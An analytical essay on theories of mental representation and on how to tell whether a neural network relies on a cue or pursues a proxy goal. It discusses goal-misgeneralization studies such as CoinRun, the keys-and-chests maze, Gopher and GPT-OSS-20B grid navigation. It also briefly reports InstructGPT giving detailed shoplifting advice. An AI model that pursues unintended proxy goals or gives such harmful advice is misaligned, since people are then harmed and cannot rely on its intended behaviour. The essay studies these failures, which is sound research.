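Karen Neander argues that what a state represents depends on the systems that produce it. The frog's visual system has the function of responding to certain visible features, and it cannot detect nutritional value. So on her view the state represents a small, dark, moving thing, and it is accurate when the pellet triggers it. It would be an error if, for example, a damaged neuron triggered the state when nothing was there. Harding notes that philosophers with this kind of view usually deny that an unfavorable environment causes misrepresentation.

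Ruth Millikan's answer depends on the systems that use the state, called its consumers. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when it put food in their stomachs, so the state represents food and is in error when a pellet causes it. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the idea to monkeys' alarm calls, where the consumers are the monkeys that hear the call. The call's content is the circumstance in which their response would help them survive. The usual complaint about Millikan's view is that it implies the frog represents something it cannot detect. Neander's view has the opposite problem, since it implies that a frog with a stomach full of lead has made no visual mistake.

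Fodor's theory, asymmetric dependence, does not appeal to functions. It holds that a state represents dogs if other things trigger it only because dogs do, and not the other way round. Horses in poor light trigger the "dog" state because dogs do. In better light, dogs would still trigger it but horses would not. In the frog's case, flies trigger the state only because small dark moving things do. If flies turned white, the frog would ignore them but still snap at dark pellets, so on this theory the state represents small dark moving things. A common objection is that the theory describes the difference between correct and mistaken uses without explaining where it comes from.

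Nicholas Shea starts from a task that natural selection or learning has stabilised. A representation has a relation to the world that the system can exploit to perform the task, which may be a correlation or a correspondence like that between a map and a city. The representation's content comes from whichever relation explains the system's success. The frog's task is to get food. The state that makes it snap correlates with both food and dark moving things. The correlation with food directly explains the frog's success, while the correlation with dark moving things explains it only because most of those things are food. On this reasoning, the state represents food.

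In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman objects to tying representation to success. If he reads a map of Toronto with the compass reversed, he will reliably get lost, but he still has a map of Toronto. He requires only that the representation enable robust behaviour, which can include robust failure.

None of these theories has won general acceptance. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to solve the problem and reports a consensus that none has solved it convincingly. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan wrote that neither informational nor teleological theories are enough to pick out the fine-grained content that we assume mental representations have.

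### Applying the theories to two cues

These philosophers did not develop their theories for classifiers with two perfectly correlated cues, so what follows extends their views. Suppose the cat and dog classifier that uses only cue A has a middle unit that copies A and determines the answer. In training, the unit is positive exactly when A points to "cat", which is also exactly when B does and when the picture shows a cat.

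| What fixes the content | The frog's state represents | The classifier's unit represents |
|---|---|---|
| What its producers respond to | Small dark moving thing | Cue A |
| What its consumers need | Food | Cat |
| Asymmetric dependence | Small dark moving thing | Cue A |
| The relation that explains success | Food | Cat |

The earlier layers respond to A, and B accompanies a positive unit only because it occurs with A. So on the theories in the first and third rows, the unit represents A. The later layers answer "cat" when the unit is positive, and training rewarded this answer only when the picture showed a cat. So on the other two theories, the unit represents a cat, and each cue is only a sign of one. If a picture of a dog contains the version of cue A that points to "cat", the unit is accurate on the first and third theories and mistaken on the others.

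The results change if the unit adds up both cues. Its consumers still need a cat, but each cue now raises the unit's activation independently. Neither effect depends on the other, so Fodor's theory seems to leave the content as "A or B". The disjunction problem then returns even though the network has made no mistakes.

The theories also conflict over the 100 maze agents that differed only in their random seeds. Some of these agents seem to have found the yellow line mainly through the green colour grid, and others through the red one. If content depends on what a state's producers respond to, the seed changed what the agents' states represent. If content depends on what the state's consumers need, all the agents may represent the same thing, the location of the rewarded target.

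### Whether training can favour one of two equally rewarded cues

Theories based on function must specify what training selected the state to do, which is difficult when two features always occur together. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difficulty with a toy that sorts balls through layers of ever smaller holes. The smallest balls are all green, so only green balls reach the bottom. The toy selects for small size, and the balls that reach the bottom are green only because the smallest balls happen to be green. We know this because whether a ball passes through a hole depends on its size.

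If two cues are always right, the reward can't distinguish them in this way. But training depends on more than the reward. Suppose a classifier's score is

wA × A + wB × B,

where wA and wB are weights, and the score should be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Suppose training lowers the squared error in small steps, changing each weight in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the cue's value. If both cues are coded as ±1, the two weights always change by the same amount, so any difference between them at the end was there at the start.

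If B is instead coded as ±2, with A still at ±1 and both weights starting at zero, B's weight grows twice as fast as A's. The error reaches zero when wA + 2wB = 1, which gives wA = 0.2 and wB = 0.4. In a picture of a cat, A contributes 0.2 to the score and B contributes 0.8, so B has four times the influence of A, although both cues were always right in training. If A points to "cat" and B to "dog", the score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the classifier answers "dog".

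Training can therefore favour one of two equally rewarded cues, and the cause may be as trivial as the cue's scale. It is harder to say whether training gave the classifier the function of detecting B. Someone with Neander's view could say that it did, because B's stronger signal explains why B's weight grew. Someone with Millikan's view could reply that the classifier would have earned the same reward by using A, so its use of B is only a means of detecting cats.

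Another difficulty is that an engineer could type in the weights 0.2 and 0.4 by hand. This classifier would respond to every input exactly as the trained one does, but it would have no training history to give its states a function. Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person, raises the same issue. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled representational content at first, but would acquire it by learning from feedback. A classifier with fixed weights would never acquire it. This is awkward for anyone who wants content to explain what a network does, because every probe, ablation and patch would give the same result in both classifiers.

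### What an input that separates the cues reveals

Even if nobody had ever made the conflicting picture, it would still be true that the classifier with weights of 0.2 and 0.4 would label it "dog" if shown it. A conflict test of a network with fixed weights therefore reveals a fact that held before the test. On Fodor's theory, this fact also bears on content, because the theory is about what would trigger the state in other circumstances. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, the test shows which sign of a cat the classifier uses, but the unit is about cats both before and after the test.

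Feedback from further training or natural selection can create a new fact about what a state is about. If the engineer trains the classifier further on pictures in which A and B conflict and A is always right, the weights change, and the training history then includes cases in which following B was a mistake. Similarly, if pellets became common in the pond, natural selection might begin to favour frogs that could tell them from flies.

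Testing with conflicting inputs is a problem for frogs as well as networks, because the inputs are unfamiliar. Baker and colleagues warn that conclusions from cardboard worms would fail if frogs used different internal mechanisms for such unnatural objects. It can also be hard to describe the response correctly. The maze agents that seemed to switch from colour to shape already had their dispositions before the test, but neither "colour" nor "shape" described them well.

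### Harding's three tests

Harding does not choose between theories of content. She takes three conditions on representation that many philosophers accept and turns each into an experiment on a network:

- **Information:** a probe can decode the property from the activations.
- **Use:** reducing that information, and as little else as possible, makes the output worse in the way one would expect.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property, and correcting them improves the output.

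Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activations, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins. The intervention in the second test should make every successful and plausible probe for the property less certain and leave the outputs of probes for other properties about the same. The requirement that the output worsen in the expected way guards against general damage. For example, erasing the number of a singular subject should make a model give "is" and "are" about equal probability. If the model instead gives "was" a probability of 99% and "were" 1%, the intervention has disturbed tense.

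Her example of misrepresentation is the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose BERT wrongly classifies it as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that BERT has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher alters the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing their other classifications. If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the suspicion was right. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) turns the condition into a patching test, much like an interchange intervention. Copying in information about a property from another input should make the model more likely to treat the current input as having that property.

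When two cues are perfectly correlated, the test for use can't be run on the training pictures. Every picture has the same label for A as for B, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other, and no intervention can make one less certain without changing the other. The test requires inputs that separate the cues, and the choice of those inputs affects the result. The test for misrepresentation also requires a standard for a better output. When the cues in a picture conflict, correcting the unit to match A improves the answer if the task is to follow A and makes it worse if the task is to follow B.

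Whether a network can be wrong also depends on how we describe it. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that judges whether two items are the same but labels one unequal pair as equal. If its algorithm is "check whether they are the same", the network misrepresents that pair. But an algorithm with an exception for that pair describes the network perfectly, and under that description it makes no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, with the exception in place of the pellet. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may be preferable because it is likely to be more useful for prediction, or because a larger system treats the network's answer as an error and corrects it. The first reason depends on the researcher's purposes, but the second depends on a fact about the network's surroundings that someone could check.

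### Representation as information, as usable and as used

Researchers in different fields also set different standards for calling something a representation. Baker and colleagues group these standards into three levels but do not rank them.

By the least demanding standard, which is common in machine learning, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. The unit that copies A would, by this standard, represent A, B and the presence of a cat.

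At the next level, the information must be useful for the system's goals, in a format that the system could use, or both. A linear probe is a typical test of format. When goals are considered, a state can be wrong. Suppose a brain area responds in the same way to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces. As a carrier of information, it correctly indicates "face or socket". If its task is to identify people, its response to a socket is a mistake. But someone has to choose the task. The texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat looking for a way through, but useful to a rat looking for a place to climb out. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this level provides no way to settle disagreements about the task.

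At the most demanding level, the state must affect what the system does. This rules out decodable information that the system does not use, but it does not determine the state's content. Biologists established the role of the frog's tectum long ago, but they and philosophers still debate what its states represent.

Landau and Keren raise a related objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that large AI models are converging on a shared representation of one underlying reality. The evidence for it is that different models increasingly agree about which inputs are similar, but Landau and Keren argue that this agreement can't show what the models represent. They also cite a follow-up study in which many of the reported similarities between models disappeared after the researchers corrected for chance correlations, which become more numerous in larger models.

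Two small classifiers can show the problem without any chance correlations. One has a middle unit that copies A, and the other has one that copies B. The two units have the same value on every training picture, so any similarity measure computed from those pictures would show perfect agreement between the classifiers, even though they would give opposite answers whenever A and B conflict.

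## When relying on a cue amounts to pursuing a proxy goal

Suppose a classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which the wolves stood on snow and the huskies on grass. If it labels a husky on snow "wolf", it relies on snow, but few people would say that it wants snow. Yet it seems natural to say that a maze agent wants yellow things if it passes up a red line for a yellow gem. Both networks are fixed calculations, and each learned a cue that was always right in training. A proxy goal is an unintended goal that coincided with the intended one during training. Why might yellow be a proxy goal for the agent when snow is only a cue for the classifier?

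### What pursuit adds to reliance

Competence outside training doesn't distinguish the agent from the classifier. The agent finds gems in mazes it has never encountered, and on new photographs the classifier just as reliably labels nearly every animal on snow a wolf.

A better way to distinguish pursuing a cue from merely relying on it is to check whether the agent reaches the same end by different means. An agent that relies on yellow changes its moves when the yellow object changes, while one that pursues yellow also changes them when the walls change, so that it still reaches the yellow object. The agent reaches the gem in different mazes, even though the moves that work in one would be useless in another. The classifier does nothing comparable, because it has only one way to output "wolf", and that output doesn't affect the snow.

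Pursuing a goal doesn't seem to require planning, meaning working out later steps before taking the first, though some people would add that condition. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays at a high level even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is a far simpler description of it than a list of its weights.

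Another possible criterion for pursuing a goal is having an internal state that represents the target and guides the agent's moves. The cheese-seeking agent has at least part of such a state, since changing one activation could redirect it. But an agent might have many local habits that together bring it to one place, with nothing in its network representing that place. People who study agents disagree about whether that would count as pursuit.

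### Goals as the best prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this is a good way to predict it. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

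Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The "device" description predicts each move from the previous move and the kind of square ahead. The "agent" description assumes that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of mistakes. If the two descriptions give the observed moves probabilities D and A, and neither is favoured in advance, then

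probability that the triangle is an agent = A / (A + D).

The table gives −ln A and −ln D, so a lower number means a better prediction. A gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Movement | Agent description | Device description |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 11.31 | 18.16 |
| Running in circles | 37.48 | 18.01 |
| Following the walls | 45.55 | 20.09 |
| Random moves | 144.11 | 141.64 |
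| Heading for one balloon, then another | 92.14 | 64.49 |
| The same, if the agent may change its goal | 30.30 | 64.49 |

For the direct route, the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The last two rows describe the same moves, but the triangle counts as a device if an agent must keep one goal and as an agent if it may switch goals. Someone might also say that the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls, but the agent description allowed only goals of reaching a balloon. The random moves count as a device's with a probability of 0.92, although neither description predicts them well, because the calculation only compares the two descriptions with each other.

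MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a goal helps to predict a system's actions compared with guessing. For each level of success at the goal, they take the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. The score for a single decision is

score = average of [ln q(action taken) − ln(1/n)],

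where n is the number of available actions and q is the probability that the prediction gives to the action. They use whichever level of success makes the score highest, and add up the terms if there are several decisions.

A mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%. If q is the probability predicted for the move the mouse makes, the average of ln q is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting 50% for each side gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that picks a side at random with equal probability scores 0.

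The wolf classifier's score depends on which goal we assume it has. It scores 0 for any goal about the amount of snow in the photograph, because a label can't affect the snow. If it always follows snow, it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse, for the goal of saying "wolf" when there is snow and "husky" when there isn't. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the highest possible score for some goal about its own actions. They therefore advise against, for example, measuring a language model's goals in terms of the text it writes.

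The measure can also favour a goal that is too narrow. Suppose there are four doors, with cheese behind the first two, and a mouse always takes the first. The goal "reach cheese" gives each of those two doors probability 1/2, so it scores ln(1/2) − ln(1/4) = 0.69. The goal "reach the first door" predicts the mouse's choice perfectly and scores 1.39. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a grid when they enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell as the area grew, but the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so appeared to pursue only those.

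### Adapting to different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that methods like that of Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as much as possible, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive.

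One of their examples is a mouse on ice, with a square on either side of it. The mouse lands on the side it chooses 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse steps right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it steps left, the probability is 0.30. So a mouse that wants cheese should step right. But so should a mouse that only wants to be on the right, and a mouse with a habit of stepping right would do so too. Changing the cheese's usual place or the effect of the ice, and giving the mouse time to learn about the change, would separate them:

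| Change | Wants cheese | Wants to be on the right | Habit of stepping right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right | Right | Right |
| Cheese is on the left 90% of the time | Left | Right | Right |
| Ice reverses 75% of steps | Left | Left | Right |

Only the last row distinguishes pursuing a place from making a particular movement. Most tests with conflicting cues move the cue, which would not reveal this difference.

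This definition has an awkward consequence for trained networks. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the agent is the thermostat together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most networks trained by reward. Once training stops, the network can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, so the agent is the network plus its training.

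If so, it is unclear whether the yellow-line agents have a proxy goal at all. If the reward had been for gems, training would have produced networks that went to gems, so the whole system adapts to the reward, which was the intended goal. The preference for yellow belongs to the finished network, which has no goals of its own by this standard. That conclusion seems too strong, because a finished network can still find its way to a yellow object through mazes built after its training ended. Kenton and colleagues' test remains useful for systems that can learn about new effects while they run, such as a language model that reads a description of its situation.

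### Looking for the goal inside the network

If researchers could find a network's goal in its activations, they would not have to infer it from the situations they tested. MacDermott and colleagues mention this as a possible advantage over their own method. But a state that looks like a goal may not be the goal the agent acts on. This happened in CoinRun, another of the games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Its network has two outputs, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses this estimate to improve the actor.

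Reading the agent's goal from its critic would have led to the wrong prediction of its behaviour. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. To test whether the actor had the same target, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, so an agent with that target should have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

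Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals have a recognisable form inside a network. Different systems can pursue cheese through different internal processes, and one system may have several such processes. A goal may also depend partly on the surroundings. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Theories of what an internal state is about disagree over such cases. They also cite research on mice in which brain cells tracked progress through a task, and conclude that an animal need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it.

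Their own experiment is less persuasive. They trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and trained another classifier to tell from the weights which task each had learned. This last classifier did no better than chance. But the test used raw weights, whereas most searches for internal goals use activations. A probe's failure also doesn't show that the information is missing. Finally, the experiment treats a classifier's task as its goal, and the wolf example is a reason to doubt that.

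### Whether the tests assume what they find

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that researchers who test behaviour must first specify the possible goals, and that there is no settled way to do this. A mouse that goes to cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now rather than later, or relief from hunger. The four-door example supports their argument, because the mouse's score depends on whether the goal is specified as "reach cheese" or "reach the first door", even though its behaviour is the same.

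They object similarly to tests of internal states. Xu and Rivera, for instance, trained a classifier to tell from a network's activations whether it had been trained with sparse or frequent feedback, and treated sparse feedback as the mark of goal-directedness. On this account, the classifier can at best detect what Xu and Rivera had already decided to call goal-directed.

Other objections are weaker. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, and a mouse that falls into the same black hole whichever way it goes. In both cases every action achieves equally much, so the most random behaviour is to choose by coin toss, and MacDermott and colleagues' score is 0 whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the score is 0 in the first case, but say that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed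 towards cheese. MacDermott and colleagues have a reasonable reply, which is that the score measures evidence, and a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that there is none.

The sceptics' strongest point is that a measurement describes how well a particular model fits a system, and that attributing different goals to the system may predict its behaviour equally well. But once someone specifies the candidate goals and the situations, it is a matter of fact which candidate predicts best. Reliance on a feature likewise has a definite value once someone specifies the replacement and the inputs. The sceptics propose putting systems in realistic simulations and observing features such as persistence under changing conditions. This would provide better evidence than a toy grid, but an observer would still have to specify what the system was persisting in.

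### Wrong goal or lost ability

An agent can do badly in a new situation because it has lost its abilities or because it uses them for something else. Researchers call the second case goal misgeneralization. By the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new situation but the agent description still predicts its moves better than the device description does. To try this out, the researchers used a grid with a target square and let the possible goals be all the squares that the agent could reach:

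| Behaviour | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|
| Reaches the target wherever it is | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the target used to be | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 0.0674 |

The calculation distinguishes the misdirected agent from the lost one, but its list of candidate goals already included the one the misdirected agent was pursuing. It would not find a goal such as "yellow things" unless someone had added it to the list. The researchers also say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

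*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. In training, a partner that knew the order often led the way. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of ability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. Acting at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, so the agent did worse because it kept its abilities.

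Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They provisionally count it as capable if tuning it to do the task well would be quick compared with training a new system from scratch. This rules out agents that miss the intended goal because it has become too hard for them. But they count a system as having a goal as long as its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, even without an internal representation or a desire. Their definition covers any kind of learning system.

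The wolf classifier may therefore count as pursuing a proxy goal, since it labels snowy pictures very reliably and a few photographs of huskies on snow might be enough to correct it. This definition nearly removes the distinction between reliance and pursuit, although Shah and colleagues say that the task they attribute to a network should not be trivial. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* keeps the distinction by considering only agents that act on an environment. For such agents, ability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works, and a goal corresponds to the reward. The researchers think the two are hard to separate in a classifier.

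One of Shah and colleagues' examples falls between the two. They gave Gopher, a language model, ten examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When they then asked for 6 + 2, it often asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. They describe its goal as asking at least one question before it answers. It seems at least as natural to say it copied a pattern, since nothing in the test shows it finding a different way to get its question asked.

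Training records also help show whether a model has misgeneralized. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery shop. Perhaps it learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers. In that case the model did what its training encouraged, and there was no misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct.

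### Several goals for one record

At least three goals fit the agent's training record equally well because the coin in CoinRun was always beside the end wall. The table shows where these goals differ.

| Possible goal | Coin somewhere else in the level | Permeable end wall, no coin beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Has no reason to go through |
| Reach the end wall | Goes on to the wall | Stops at the wall |
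| Keep moving right | Goes on to the wall | Goes through |
| What the agent did | Usually went on to the wall | Went through every time |

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the agent as having "in fact" learned a single definite goal, to go to the end of the level. This is a fair summary of the first test, but the second suggests that reaching the end was not the agent's goal. "Keep moving right" does not fit perfectly either. The agent missed the coin on its way to the end slightly less often than an agent that could not detect coins would have, so the coin may still have attracted it a little. Other goals that nobody has listed may also fit both tests.

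If an agent will only play levels that end with a coin beside a wall, it makes no practical difference which goal we attribute to it. The choice matters when the candidate goals would lead to different actions in a situation the agent will meet. Designers often can't foresee these situations, but they can include some of them in training. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to pursue it in the test.

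An agent can also bring about such a situation by itself. In a game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, and when a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. One agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. Its training was therefore consistent with both "collect shields while there are monsters" and "prefer shields to apples". In games of 200 steps, the agent destroyed the monsters, which put it in a situation it had rarely met in training, and it then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did not keep collecting shields in this way.

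Sometimes the proxy is a useful means to the intended goal. In a maze game from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest took one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. It also occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that show on screen how many it holds. An agent pursuing keys only to open chests would do neither. Pursuing keys for their own sake would explain the first behavior but not the second, because the pictures are not keys. When the agent chased the pictures, it seems to have been following what keys look like.

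### A key that opened nothing

Language models can also be drawn to useless keys, although their training includes far more than one game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, move through grids towards a goal square. The model received the full layout of each grid as text. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and more maze-like. Every move was on a shortest path in grids without inner walls, compared with 66.6% of moves in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

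The researchers then added keys. In one grid, the model needed the key to open a locked door that blocked the way. In another, they removed the door, which made the key useless. A third grid had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. They ran the model about 100 times in each setting, and also ran it on a copy of the third grid without the key for comparison.

| Setting | Picked up the key | Reached the goal | Moves on a shortest path |
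|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Key but no door | 17% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Key on one of two equal paths | 67.3% | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| The same two paths without a key | | 75.5% | 74.3% |

The fall from 100% to 17% is evidence that the model mostly picks up keys as a means to an end. It usually left the key alone when picking it up no longer helped, much as Kenton and colleagues' definition requires of an agent.

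The other results suggest that the model is drawn towards the key, but how strongly is hard to judge. Where there was no door, 75% of the moves off the shortest path went towards the key. But each step on an open grid takes the model either nearer to the key or farther from it, so a model that made mistakes at random might go towards the key about half the time, or more if the key lay in the direction where most mistakes were possible. The model chose the path with the key 67.3% of the time, which is well above an even split. Attributing the excess to the key would also require knowing how often the model took the same path when there was no key on it, and the main results do not include that figure. The difference in how often it reached the goal, 71.4% against 75.5%, could easily be chance.

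Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model is drawn to keys because the goal in the prompt conflicts with associations from its training, where keys often go with progress in games, and the model doesn't always suppress these associations. This comes close to attributing a motive to the model, a leftover interest in keys that competes with its instructions. The evidence for such a motive is that the model picked up keys it did not need and tended to move towards them.

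At least two other explanations fit the same evidence. The model may be drawn to any unusual symbol in the grid, in which case the key is only a cue. Or it may have been following its instructions. The prompt explained what the letters for the key and the door meant, and a cautious reader might pick up a key in case a door turned up. Replacing the key with a meaningless symbol would test the first explanation, and stating plainly that the key has no use would test the second. If the tests ruled out both explanations, and the model also took detours or got around obstacles to reach keys, it would be more reasonable to say that getting keys was one of its goals.

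Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's activations to learn whether its mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid or a failure to pursue the goal. A probe with 1,024 hidden units identified the contents of each square with about 70% to 76% accuracy, depending on the size of the grid. At the grid size where this probe was most accurate, a linear probe reached only 39.1%. The decoded maps placed the model and its goal in roughly the right areas but represented walls poorly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were among the best moves on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from inaccurate representations and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

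That conclusion needs a baseline, because in an open grid two of the four moves usually lead towards any given square. Even a map with the goal in a random place would therefore account for many of the mistakes. The maps accounted for more of the moves when the researchers allowed several likely positions for the model and its goal instead of one, but any longer list of positions would make more moves count as correct.

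It is also uncertain whether the model uses the map that the probes decode. The researchers patched in activations from grids where the model or its goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they patched all the layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model output its move. Patching one layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. A decoded map can explain why a move was a mistake only if the model used it, and these experiments have not established that it did.
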